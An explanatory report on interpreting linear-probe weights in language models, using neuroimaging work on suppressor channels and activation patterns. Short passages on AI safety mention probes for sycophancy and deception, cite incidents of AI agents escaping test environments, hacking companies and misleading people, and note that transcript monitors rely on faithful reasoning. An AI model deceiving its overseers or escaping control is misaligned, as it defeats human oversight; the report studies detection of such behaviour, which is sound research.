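# What the weights of linear probes show about language models: lessons from brain decoding

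## Decoders, probes and what their weights are taken to show

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to detect some property, such as whether the statement the model is processing is true. It consists mainly of a list of weights, one for each number in the model's internal state. Researchers often also examine these weights to find out where in the model the information sits. Neuroscientists had earlier used nearly the same tool on brain recordings, and examined its weights to locate information in the brain. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) argued in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that this practice can mislead, because a good classifier may give a large weight to a measurement that carries no signal. Whether their warning applies to language models depends on how similar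 the tools and the data are in the two fields.

### Brain decoders

*Testing for interactions in multivariate data* (Penny, Sambrook and Renoult, 2026) defines decoding as predicting experimental variables from brain activity, and encoding as the reverse. A decoder needs recordings from many places at once. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity, in blocks of tissue called voxels. A typical voxel is 27 cubic millimetres and averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, according to the overview *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages at electrodes on the scalp. Haufe and colleagues call each coordinate of such data a "channel", whether it is a voxel, an electrode or something computed from them.

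Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, explain the decoding procedure with an invented experiment. Volunteers in a scanner look at striped patches tilted in one of two directions. The experimenters record the fMRI response on each trial and choose to keep only the voxels in part of the primary visual cortex. With N voxels, each trial is a point in N-dimensional space. They train a classifier on some of the labelled trials, fitting a flat boundary between the two groups of points, and test it on the rest. They repeat this until every part of the data has been used for testing, then average the results. If the average accuracy is statistically better than chance, they conclude that the activity distinguishes the two tilts.

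Decoding from EEG works in almost the same way. In *A causal role of the NMDA receptor in recurrent processing*, the experimenters trained classifiers on the raw voltages at all electrodes to distinguish trials with a certain visual feature from trials without it. One feature was the Kanizsa illusion, in which people see the edges of a shape that isn't drawn. They split each participant's trials into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and did this separately for every moment of the recording.

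### Linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out the computation. The model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. A stack of layers then refines it. In each layer an attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward sublayer transforms the result, and the model adds both outputs to what was already there:

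new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a large matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary.

An activation, written h, is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token, or an average of such vectors over several tokens. Most probes use activations from the residual stream, which commonly have several thousand entries. Each entry is what Haufe and colleagues call a channel. Researchers can record every entry exactly, which is not possible with any brain scanner. In other respects, *Understanding Large Language Models* treats linear probing as "essentially equivalent" to multivariate pattern analysis, the neuroscientists' formal name for decoding.

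Researchers train probes on labelled text. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built a probe for sycophancy, the tendency to defer to a user against the facts. In their examples, a professor states a belief and asks the assistant what it believes. Replies that agree with a false belief are positive examples, and truthful replies are negative ones. About 29% of the negatives agree with a professor who is right, so a probe that had only learned to detect agreement would misclassify them. Bajwa and Poesio ran the conversations through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and recorded activations only at the tokens of the reply, where the sycophancy occurs.

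They then had to decide which tokens and which layer to use. They could score the last token of the reply, or score every token and average the scores, which for a linear probe is equivalent to scoring the average activation. They chose the layer by comparing how well probes at different layers separated the two classes. They held back a fifth of the examples for testing, and kept a separate set about arithmetic to see whether the probe would work on a subject it wasn't trained on.

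### Scores and how researchers fit the weights

A probe's score is the weighted sum of the activation's entries. Take a toy model whose activations have three entries, and a probe with weights w = (0.8, −0.5, 0.1). For the activation h = (2, 1, −3) the score is

0.8 × 2 + (−0.5) × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8

For h = (0.5, 2, 1), the score is 0.4 − 1.0 + 0.1 = −0.5. If the probe is meant to detect truth, the first statement looks more likely to be true than the second. Many probes also add a constant, which shifts every score by the same amount.

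The usual measure of a probe's quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose two true statements score 0.8 and 0.1, and two false ones score −0.5 and 0.3. The true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The AUROC is meaningful only on held-out examples, which were not used to train the probe. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC to accuracy because it depends only on the order of the scores, whereas accuracy requires a cut-off, and no single cut-off suits every kind of probe.

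The simplest of several ways to compute the weights is the difference of means, δ, which is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative examples. Papers on truth probes also call it the mass-mean direction. If the first channel averages 1.2 for true statements and 0.4 for false ones, the first entry of δ is 0.8. This calculation does not account for how much the activations vary within each class.

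Covariance describes how two channels vary together. It is positive if they tend to rise above their averages together, negative if one tends to rise while the other falls, and zero if they have no linear relation. The covariance matrix Σ contains the covariance of every pair of channels, with each channel's own variance on the diagonal. Researchers can compute it around each class's own average, which gives the within-class covariance, or around the average of all the data, which gives the total covariance. The total covariance also includes the spread due to the difference between the two classes' averages.

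Linear discriminant analysis, the method in the EEG example above, combines the two ingredients:

w = Σ⁻¹δ, with Σ the within-class covariance

The result is the Fisher direction. Multiplying by the inverse matrix shrinks the weights along directions in which examples of the same class vary widely and enlarges them along directions in which they vary little. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that this direction maximises the variance of the score between classes relative to its variance within them. If the two classes form bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC. A model has thousands of channels, and researchers often have fewer examples than channels. The estimated matrix then has no inverse, and the standard fix is to add a constant λ to its diagonal. As λ grows, the direction of the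 weights approaches that of the difference between the class means.

Logistic regression converts each score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so that a score of 0.8 becomes 0.69 and a score of −0.5 becomes 0.38. It adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, and researchers usually add a penalty on large weights to keep the fit stable. For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and unlimited data, logistic regression also finds the Fisher direction. With few examples and thousands of channels, it may find a different one. Sadeghi and Becker point out that if the training examples are perfectly separable and the penalty is weak, the weights tend towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between the classes.

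Haufe and colleagues call a decoder's weight vector an extraction filter, however the decoder was fitted, because multiplying the data by it extracts a signal. This report also uses "filter" for the weight vector of a probe.

### Probing for truth, deception and goals

Much of the interest in probes comes from AI safety, because a model's text may not reliably reflect what it has computed. A truth probe might let an operator catch a false answer even when the wording gives no hint of it. For example, *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) applies an existing truth probe to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, while the model judges factual statements after being told to answer deceptively.

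The reason for using probes is more pressing in the case of deception. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites recent incidents in which AI agents escaped from their test environments, hacked companies and tried to mislead people. A second language model can watch for such behaviour by reading transcripts, but this takes much more compute than running a probe, and the strongest monitors of this kind depend on the agent's written reasoning being faithful. Hollinsworth and colleagues train their probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, so they don't have to define an intention to deceive.

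Goals are hard to infer from behaviour alone. An agent that fails at a task may lack the ability or may be pursuing something else, and an agent with a bad goal may behave well while doing so serves that goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore also examine a model's activations. They have OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid towards a target square, and train probes, some of them nonlinear, to recover the model's position, the target's location and the model's planned moves from its activations.

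### Four ways of reading the weights

The most direct way to interpret a weight vector is to pick out its largest entries. Haufe and colleagues say it is a widespread but mistaken belief that channels with large weights are strongly related to the experimental condition. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, interpret the weights of individual neurons, the units inside the feed-forward sublayers, in a similar way. They fit a logistic regression that predicts whether an answer is a hallucination (plausible but false), with a penalty that drives most weights to exactly zero, and call the neurons that keep a positive weight "hallucination-associated neurons". *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) pursues the objection that the penalty may keep one neuron from a group that varies together and discard the others. Tiwari and colleagues rank larger units, the "features"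 of a sparse autoencoder, by how strongly the probe's weight vector aligns with each one. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction.

Other researchers compare the directions of whole weight vectors. The cosine between two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Someone who trains truth probes on two different topics may take a high cosine as a sign that the model has one general representation of truth, and a low cosine as a sign that it has several. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares probes this way, using both the ordinary cosine and a variant that accounts for the covariance of the data.

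A probe's weight vector has as many entries as the activation, so a researcher can also treat it as an activation and project it onto the vocabulary. The researcher multiplies it by the unembedding and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest values, in the hope that they show what the probe detects. This technique, the logit lens, was originally a way to inspect activations between layers. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) applies it to the weights of linear probes that estimate how important a reasoning step is. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) identifies the technique's main weakness, which is that it assumes the middle layers use the same coordinates as the output.

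Finally, researchers use the weights as a steering vector. They add a multiple of w to the activation while the model is writing and check whether its behaviour changes in the expected direction. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, study cases in which the developer's and user's instructions conflict, for instance over whether to answer in JSON, a structured data format, or in plain text. They train probes to predict which instruction the model will follow, then add the probes' weight vectors to the residual stream to try to change which one it follows. A large enough vector in almost any direction will disturb a model, so Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at strengths that disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

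### Decoding, location and use

A high AUROC on held-out examples shows that a classifier can recover information about a property from the activations. It does not show where that information is expressed (which channels change with the property, and in which direction) or whether the model uses it (whether its output would change if someone altered only that information).

Neuroscientists have often taken the fact that information can be decoded from a pattern of neural activity as strong evidence that the pattern represents it. Ritchie and colleagues call this inference the "decoder's dictum" and reject it. They argue that a state represents something only if it carries the information and plays a role in the system because it does. A linear classifier will exploit any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain does. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction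 to Language Models Part II*, make the same point about probes with an analogy. If block letters spelling a word were thrown into a pond, someone with a good enough instrument might be able to work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond makes no use of it.

Where information is represented is also a separate question from whether it can be decoded, even leaving aside whether it is used. *Decoding the Semantic Content of Natural Movies from Human Brain Activity* warns that the voxels that help a decoder recognise a category need not be the voxels that represent it. How much this matters depends on what the decoder is for, as Haufe and colleagues illustrate with two users of brain recordings. A brain-computer interface, which translates a paralysed patient's brain activity into messages or commands, only has to be accurate, so its designers can leave the weights uninterpreted.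 The same is true for those who decode the path of a robotic arm, an example from *Encoding and Decoding Models in Cognitive Electrophysiology*. But a surgeon who is about to remove tissue must know where a function resides, and relying on the decoder's weights might lead the surgeon to cut tissue unrelated to the function and miss the tissue involved in it.

In work on language models, an operator who runs a probe to flag suspicious answers is like the interface designer, and needs the probe to keep scoring new kinds of text correctly. A researcher who wants to remove the neurons behind a false answer is closer to the surgeon, and has to know where the model expresses the information and whether its answer depends on that information.

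## Filters: why a good decoder weights channels that carry no signal

The surgeon mistakenly reads a filter, the decoder's weight vector, as a map of the signal. According to Haufe and colleagues, a filter should amplify the signal of interest and suppress all other variation, which they call noise. This noise includes measurement error, artefacts and any brain process that the experiment isn't about.

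Amplifying the signal and suppressing the noise generally require different weights. For amplification alone, the best weights are proportional to how strongly each channel expresses the signal, which for two classes is the difference of means δ. For suppression, the weight vector should be as close as possible to perpendicular to the directions in which the noise is strongest, because noise perpendicular to the weights adds nothing to the score. Unless the signal's direction is already perpendicular to the noise, the best filter is a compromise, and you can't tell from a single weight how much of it serves each purpose.

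### The heartbeat example

The simplest example from Haufe and colleagues has two channels. Channel 1 records the signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 records the heartbeat alone. To keep the arithmetic small, suppose that the signal and the heartbeat are independent and that each is +1 or −1 with equal chance. There are then four equally likely cases:

| Signal | Heartbeat | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 − channel 2 |
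|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Someone who sees only channel 1 knows the signal when the reading is 2 or −2 but has to guess when it is 0, so they are right 75% of the time. Channel 2 alone gives 50% accuracy, which is chance. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal every time. The best weights are therefore (1, −1), equal in size, although channel 2 contains no signal. According to Haufe and colleagues, two nonzero weights show only that the signal is present in at least one of the two channels.

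A channel like channel 2 is called a suppressor. It carries no information about the label by itself, but it improves prediction by cancelling noise in another channel. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Baseline blood pressure changes with age, so a model predicts the disease better if it corrects for this change. The model therefore gives age a nonzero weight, even though old and young people are equally likely to have the disease.

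The suppressor can also be an earlier moment in the same recording. A decoder that has to distinguish the response to a stimulus from ordinary activity may do best by subtracting the activity before the stimulus from the activity after it. The earlier interval then gets a large weight, and a reader could mistakenly conclude that the brain responded to the stimulus before it appeared.

### The Gaussian example

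In the heartbeat example channel 2 is a perfect copy of the noise. Haufe and colleagues also work through a case where the two channels share only part of their noise. The two classes are Gaussian clouds with means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and they share the covariance matrix

Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The semicolon separates the rows. The difference of means is δ = (3, 0). Channel 2 has the same average and the same spread in both classes, so channel 2 alone can't predict the label. The covariance of −0.30 means that channel 2 tends to be low when channel 1 is high within a class.

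The best filter here is the Fisher direction, w = Σ⁻¹δ. To invert a two-by-two matrix, swap the diagonal entries, reverse the sign of the other two, and divide everything by the determinant:

determinant = 1.02 × 0.15 − (−0.30)² = 0.153 − 0.090 = 0.063

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.063) × [0.15, 0.30; 0.30, 1.02]

w = (1/0.063) × (0.15 × 3, 0.30 × 3) ≈ (7.1, 14.3)

Only the ratio of the weights matters for classification, so they can be written as (1, 2). The channel with no signal gets twice the weight of the channel with signal.

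The reason for the 2 is easy to see. Within a class, whenever channel 2 is one unit above its average, channel 1 is on average two units below its own, since −0.30/0.15 = −2. Adding twice channel 2 cancels that part of the noise. The variance of the score within a class falls from 1.02 to

1.02 + 4 × (−0.30) + 4 × 0.15 = 0.42

while the class averages stay 3 apart. In the simulated data of Haufe and colleagues, the correlation with the label is 0.83 for channel 1, 0.04 for channel 2 and 0.92 for the filter's score. The 0.04 is an accident of the finite sample, as the true correlation is zero. With a cut-off halfway between the classes, channel 1 alone misclassifies about 7% of examples and the filter about 1%.

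The ratio of the weights depends on the units. Channel 2 varies little, so it needs a large weight to cancel the noise in channel 1. If a researcher first rescales both channels to a standard deviation of 1 within each class, the weight on channel 2 drops to 0.77 times the weight on channel 1. Channel 2 then no longer appears to matter more than channel 1, but its weight is still far from zero.

### From the filter to the argument

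The argument against reading weights as locations starts from the formula w = Σ⁻¹δ. The best filter depends on the noise covariance as well as on the signal, so two datasets with the same signal and different noise have different best filters. The Gaussian example shows that a weight can be large where there is no signal. A weight can also be zero or have the wrong sign where there is a signal. Take two channels that both rise with the label, with δ = (2, 1) and a noise variance of 1 in each, and change only the correlation between their noise:

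| Noise correlation | Best weights | Examples misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | 13% |
| 0.5 | (2, 0) | 16% |
| 0.8 | (3.3, −1.7) | 13% |
| 0.9 | (5.8, −4.2) | 9% |

The signal is the same in every row. At a correlation of 0.5, the filter gives channel 2 zero weight, even though channel 2 is higher on average for positive examples. At 0.8, channel 2's weight is negative, which could be misread as meaning that the channel falls when the label is positive. The size and sign of a channel's weight are therefore not enough to tell whether the channel expresses the signal, even when the weight is zero.

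These are the best possible weights, computed from the true means and covariance, so more data or a better fitting procedure would not change them. The last column illustrates a related finding in the review *Design principles for cost functions in optimal sensory coding*: correlations between neurons can increase, decrease or leave unchanged the information a population carries, depending mainly on how the noise correlations relate to the signal correlations.

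The weights are much safer to read if the channels' noise is uncorrelated. Each weight is then the channel's difference of means divided by its noise variance, so it has the same sign as the difference and is zero only when the means are equal. A less noisy channel still gets more weight than a noisier one with the same signal. Haufe and colleagues say that real neuroimaging data hardly ever have uncorrelated channels.

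A penalty on large weights can shrink the misleading ones, but this also reduces the noise cancelling. In the Gaussian example, adding a constant λ to the diagonal of Σ shrinks the suppressor's weight. The weights are proportional to (1, 1) at λ = 0.15 and to (1, 0.26) at λ = 1, but at λ = 1 the error is back up from 1% to about 5%. Researchers normally choose the penalty that predicts best on held-out data, so they have no reason to use one that large.

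Penalties that force most weights to zero don't solve the problem either. Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid. They placed the signal in the upper-left and lower-left corners and a strong distractor in the upper-left and upper-right corners, so the upper-right corner contained no signal. They fitted logistic regressions to 100 such datasets with no penalty, a penalty on squared weights, or a penalty that favours zeros. All the filters had large weights in the upper-right corner, and these weights were so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test. They were necessary for classification even though that corner contained no signal.

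### Does the second channel carry information after all?

The main objection is that it seems odd to call channel 2 uninformative. In the heartbeat example, when channel 1 reads 0, the signal could be either +1 or −1, and we can use channel 2 to tell which. On this view, its large weight accurately reflects how useful it is.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) states that the suppressor is independent of the label but becomes dependent on it once channel 1 is known. This happens because channel 1 is the sum of the signal and the heartbeat. The two are unrelated in general, but someone who knows their sum can work out one from the other. Statisticians call channel 1 a collider because the signal and the heartbeat both cause it.

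A channel is marginally dependent on the label if it helps to predict the label on its own, and conditionally dependent if it helps when all the other channels are already known. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) writes these as I(Xⱼ; Y) and I(Xⱼ; Y | X₋ⱼ), where Xⱼ is the channel, Y the label and X₋ⱼ all the other channels. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only when the two are independent. In the heartbeat example the label is a fair coin flip, so there is one bit to learn. Channel 1 alone gives half a bit, because it determines the label half the time. Channel 2 gives no information alone, but it gives the other half bit once channel 1 is known.

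For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance, a channel's entry in δ is zero if and only if the channel is marginally independent of the label, and its entry in w is zero if and only if the channel is conditionally independent of the label given the other channels. The second equivalence holds because the log-odds of the label equal the filter's score plus a constant, so a channel with zero weight doesn't affect them. In the row of the table above with a noise correlation of 0.5, channel 2 is the reverse of a suppressor. It carries some signal but gets zero weight because it adds nothing to what channel 1 provides.

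So the weights are a correct answer to a legitimate question, and the dispute is over whether the reader is asking that question. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who has measured several biomarkers. Which biomarkers are associated with a disease is a marginal question. Whether a particular test is necessary for the best prediction when all the others are available is a conditional question. The doctor could also ask whether some chosen group of tests could replace it, which is conditional on that group only. The paper shows that neither marginal nor conditional association implies the other. The conditional question is also harder to answer from data, as *xplainfi* (2026), a paper on software for measuring the importance of a model's inputs, points out.

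Where a signal is expressed is a marginal question, about whether each channel changes when the signal changes. Whether a channel helps predict the signal given the other channels is a conditional question, and its answer depends on what else the experimenter recorded. In the heartbeat data, channel 2 becomes worthless if channel 1 is missing. If the data contain two identical copies of channel 2, each copy is conditionally irrelevant once the other is known. But whether a patch of tissue expresses a signal shouldn't depend on where the experimenter put the other electrodes. The objection therefore justifies using the filter for prediction, but not reading its weights as a map.

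Testing one channel at a time can also miss a signal. Suppose two independent channels are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is positive when they differ. Neither channel alone predicts the label, but together they determine it. Ewald and colleagues and Raskutti and colleagues both use this example, called "exclusive or" (XOR). A linear probe would miss this signal too. Marginal independence rules out a signal that adds to a channel and shifts its average, which is the kind linear decoders detect, but not a signal that exists only in a combination of channels.

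A classifier can put weight on a suppressor and still produce a score that is statistically independent of it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* gives a variant in which channel 1 equals the label minus channel 2. With the best weights, (1, 1), the score equals the label, which is independent of channel 2. The classifier "uses" channel 2 only to cancel it out of channel 1. Similarly, a hiring model with a nonzero weight on an applicant's sex may be exploiting it or correcting other inputs for its influence, and the weight alone does not show which.

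### Methods that credit suppressors

Many methods for explaining a model assign each of its inputs an importance score, and one might expect the more elaborate ones to avoid the problem. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what a range of them do in a general version of the Gaussian example. Only channel 1 contains the signal. The noise has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ in the two channels and correlation c. The best weights then satisfy

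w₂/w₁ = −c × s₁/s₂

The values from Haufe and colleagues, roughly c = −0.77, s₁ = 1.01 and s₂ = 0.39, give a ratio of 2. The ratio is zero only if the noise in the two channels is uncorrelated. It has no upper limit, because the weaker the noise in channel 2, the more a filter has to amplify it to cancel the noise in channel 1.

Most of the methods they studied give the suppressor a nonzero score whenever c is not zero. For a linear classifier, methods based on the gradient (how much the output changes when an input changes slightly) return the weights. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier around one example, returns approximately the same weights. SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory, also gives the suppressor a nonzero score. So do counterfactual explanations, which find the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision.

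Permutation importance measures how much the error grows when one channel's values are shuffled across examples. Shuffling the suppressor increases the error because its values no longer match the noise in channel 1. Ewald and colleagues show that such an increase doesn't prove that a channel carries information about the target. Suppose the target has mean 0 and variance 1, and a model outputs the difference between two identical channels, also with variance 1, that are unrelated to the target. The output is always 0 and the average squared error is 1. Shuffling one channel raises the error to 3, but only because it breaks the match between the two channels. Neither channel carries any information about the target, alone or given the other. The same problem affects tests that delete an input and treat the loss of accuracy as proof that an explanation was right.

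A few methods do give the suppressor a score of exactly zero. One, derived in the next section, transforms the filter into an activation pattern. Another measures how much the average score varies with the value of a single channel. In the Gaussian example, samples with a high value in channel 2 have a correspondingly low value in channel 1, so the average score is the same for every value of channel 2. Wilming and colleagues attribute the success of these methods to their use of correlations in the data, whereas the other methods use only the model. That can't be the whole explanation, since a version of SHAP that takes the correlations into account still gives the suppressor a nonzero score.

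This analysis gives a counterexample to a way of interpreting models, not an estimate of how often the interpretation goes wrong. It notes that real suppressors will not always be perfectly uncorrelated with the label, and that if a channel contains a little of the signal, its correct importance is no longer clear. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* says that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ considerably between fields, and recommends simulations with realistic data from the field in question.

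### Whitening the data first

If correlated noise is the cause, an obvious remedy is to remove the correlations before training the classifier. Whitening does this with a linear transformation that replaces the original channels with uncorrelated ones, each with a variance of 1. Infinitely many transformations meet this description, and some keep each new channel close to one of the originals, so researchers can still display the results on the original image or scalp.

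In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) tested four whitening methods and partial regression, a related technique that replaces each channel with the part that the others can't linearly predict. They used 8 × 8 pixel images of T-shaped or L-shaped blocks on a noisy background. In some images they smoothed the background, which made neighbouring pixels correlated and turned background pixels into suppressors. They used four classification tasks, one of them linear, and three kinds of classifier, all of which reached at least 80% accuracy. Because they had placed the shapes themselves, they knew which pixels were informative and could check whether 16 importance methods ranked those pixels highest, and how far from them the remaining importance lay.

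Smoothing the background made the explanations worse, as expected. Three closely related whitening methods restored the average scores nearly to the level for unsmoothed backgrounds. A fourth method, which depends on the order in which it processes the pixels, helped less, as did partial regression. The gains varied a good deal across importance methods and classifiers. Clark and colleagues conclude that whitening often helps but does not fundamentally protect against suppressors.

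Their analysis of the two-channel case points to the reason. After each of the four whitening methods, the best classifier still has a nonzero weight on the second channel. Sphering, one of the three that did well on the images, can be worked out for the Gaussian example. It replaces channel 2 with

new channel 2 = 0.22 × channel 1 + 2.85 × channel 2

The new channel 2 is a mixture that contains some of channel 1, so it now carries some of the signal. Its weight is 0.38 times that of the new channel 1. This weight describes the new channel 2 fairly and misleads only a reader who assumes that the channel is still the old electrode.

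Partial regression is the only one of the five techniques that brings the weight on the second channel to zero. In the Gaussian example, it replaces channel 1 with channel 1 + 2 × channel 2, which is the score of the best filter, so the classifier has nothing left to cancel. But the weights still don't show which of the new channels carry the signal. The new channel 2 contains a little of the old channel 1, so its average now differs between the classes, yet its weight is zero. Clark and colleagues add that the weight will not stay at zero in higher dimensions, where each new channel depends on all of the others. When the data contain more underlying signals and noise sources than channels, whitening inevitably mixes informative and uninformative components, and it can make the explanations worse.

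## Activation patterns: recovering where a signal is expressed

Whitening changes the channels, so the new weights no longer describe the original channels. Haufe and colleagues instead leave the data and the decoder unchanged and use both to compute a second vector, the activation pattern. This vector shows how strongly each original channel expresses the signal and with what sign.

### Forward and backward models

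A forward model describes how signals give rise to the data. In the linear case, every channel is a weighted sum of the signals plus noise:

x = As + ε

The vector x contains the measured channels (for a language model, the activation h), s contains the signals, and ε is the noise. Each column of A is the activation pattern of one signal. With a single signal, the model is x = as + ε. An entry of 2 in the pattern a means that the corresponding channel rises by 2 when the signal rises by 1. In the Gaussian example above, let s be ½ for one class and −½ for the other. The data then follow x = (3, 0)s + ε, so the pattern is (3, 0), the difference of means.

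A backward model goes from the data to the signals:

Wᵀx = ŝ

Each column of W is a filter, and ŝ contains the signals that the filters extract. A probe has one filter, and ŝ is the probe's score. When the experimenter knows the signal, for example from labels, neuroscientists call the forward model an encoding model and the backward model a decoding model.

The linear forward model has a physical basis in EEG, because currents from different parts of the brain add up at each electrode. For fMRI, the model rests on the assumption that each voxel sums the contributions of several processes. The experiment also determines which variables count as the data. In optogenetics, experimenters switch neurons on and off with light and observe the animal's behaviour. Haufe and colleagues say that these experimenters would need a forward model of the behaviour, because they control the neurons.

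### The theorem

Training a decoder yields W but not A. Haufe and colleagues prove that W and the data together determine A. Assume that every channel has an average of zero, which a researcher can arrange by subtracting the averages, and that no score is a weighted sum of the others. Then exactly one matrix A satisfies x = Aŝ + ε with a residual ε that is uncorrelated with every score:

A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹

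Σₓ is the total covariance of the channels and Σₛ is the covariance of the scores. The condition on the residual means that Aŝ accounts for everything in the channels that varies linearly with the scores.

The proof is short for a single filter w with score s = wᵀx. Start from x = as + ε, with a unknown, and take the covariance of both sides with the score:

Cov(x, s) = a Var(s) + Cov(ε, s)

The last term is zero by the condition, so a = Cov(x, s)/Var(s). The score is a weighted sum of the channels, so a channel's covariance with the score is the same weighted sum of its covariances with all the channels. For all channels at once, this is Cov(x, s) = Σₓw. Therefore

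a = Σₓw / Var(s)

Any pattern that meets the condition must equal this one. This one does meet it, because the covariance of the residual ε = x − as with the score is Cov(x, s) − a Var(s), which is zero. The proof for several filters is the same, with the matrix Σₛ in place of Var(s) and multiplication by its inverse in place of the division.

Haufe and colleagues use a longer derivation, which also shows that multiplying the filter by its own pattern gives wᵀa = 1 and multiplying it by the residual gives zero. So the filter recovers the score entirely from the part of the data that the pattern describes.

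Every filter, even one with random weights, has a pattern that satisfies the condition on the residual, so the condition is not an assumption about the brain. The pattern describes how the channels vary with the score, and it describes the signal only if the score estimates the signal well.

Each entry of the pattern is the slope of a straight line fitted to one channel as a function of the score. Dividing by Var(s) changes only the length of the pattern, so for one probe it is enough to compute the covariance between each channel and the score. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), a tutorial on recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, computes the pattern in a single line, as the covariance matrix of the data times the weights. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies the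 procedure to models that predict behaviour from the connections between 400 brain regions, computing the covariance of each connection with the predicted score and averaging the results over 40 splits of the data.

In the heartbeat example, the filter (1, −1) gives a score equal to the signal. The product of channel 1 and the score averages 1 over the four equally likely cases, and the product of channel 2 and the score averages 0. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), which correctly shows that only channel 1 contains the signal.

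The Gaussian example works the same way. The total covariance is the within-class covariance plus the spread between the class means, which adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of channel 1:

Σₓ = [3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

With the filter w = (1, 2),

Σₓw = (3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (2.67, 0)

The variance of the score is also 2.67, so a = (1, 0). The suppressor has twice the weight of channel 1 in the filter but an entry of zero in the pattern.

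The weights alone would not have been enough to recover the pattern. If the two channels were uncorrelated and had equal variances, the same filter (1, 2) would have the pattern (1, 2), and channel 2 would express the signal more strongly than channel 1. *Explainable AI needs formalization*, by Haufe and colleagues, explains that the same weights that cancel noise in correlated channels would combine separate pieces of evidence in independent ones. The pseudoinverse, a standard way to reverse a matrix that has no inverse, also fails because it doesn't use the data. For a single filter, it returns the filter itself, rescaled.

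### Tests on simulated and recorded brain data

Haufe and colleagues also used their simulation with 64 channels to test how well patterns recover the truth. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each from a linear forward model. The signal made up 10% of the data, the distractor 60% and random noise 30%, with a new noise covariance for every dataset. They then correlated each estimated vector with the true activation pattern of the signal:

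| Estimated vector | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Filter, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Filter, penalty that favours zeros | 0.65 |
| Filter, penalty on squared weights | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the label | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Patterns computed from the three filters | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The three filters looked quite different, but their patterns were very similar. The patterns also varied less across datasets than the filters did, because the filters changed with the noise covariance. Haufe and colleagues often see this in practice, where two recordings of one person in the same session can give considerably different filters but fairly stable patterns. They conclude that averaging patterns across recordings makes more sense than averaging filters.

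Correlation with the label did worse than covariance because it divides by each channel's standard deviation. The strong distractor overlapped with the signal in the upper-left corner, so the channels there correlated weakly with the label, even though they expressed the signal as strongly as those in the lower-left corner.

These data came from the kind of model that the method assumes, so the simulation shows that 1,000 samples are enough to estimate a pattern in 64 channels when the assumptions hold. It doesn't show whether they hold for a brain.

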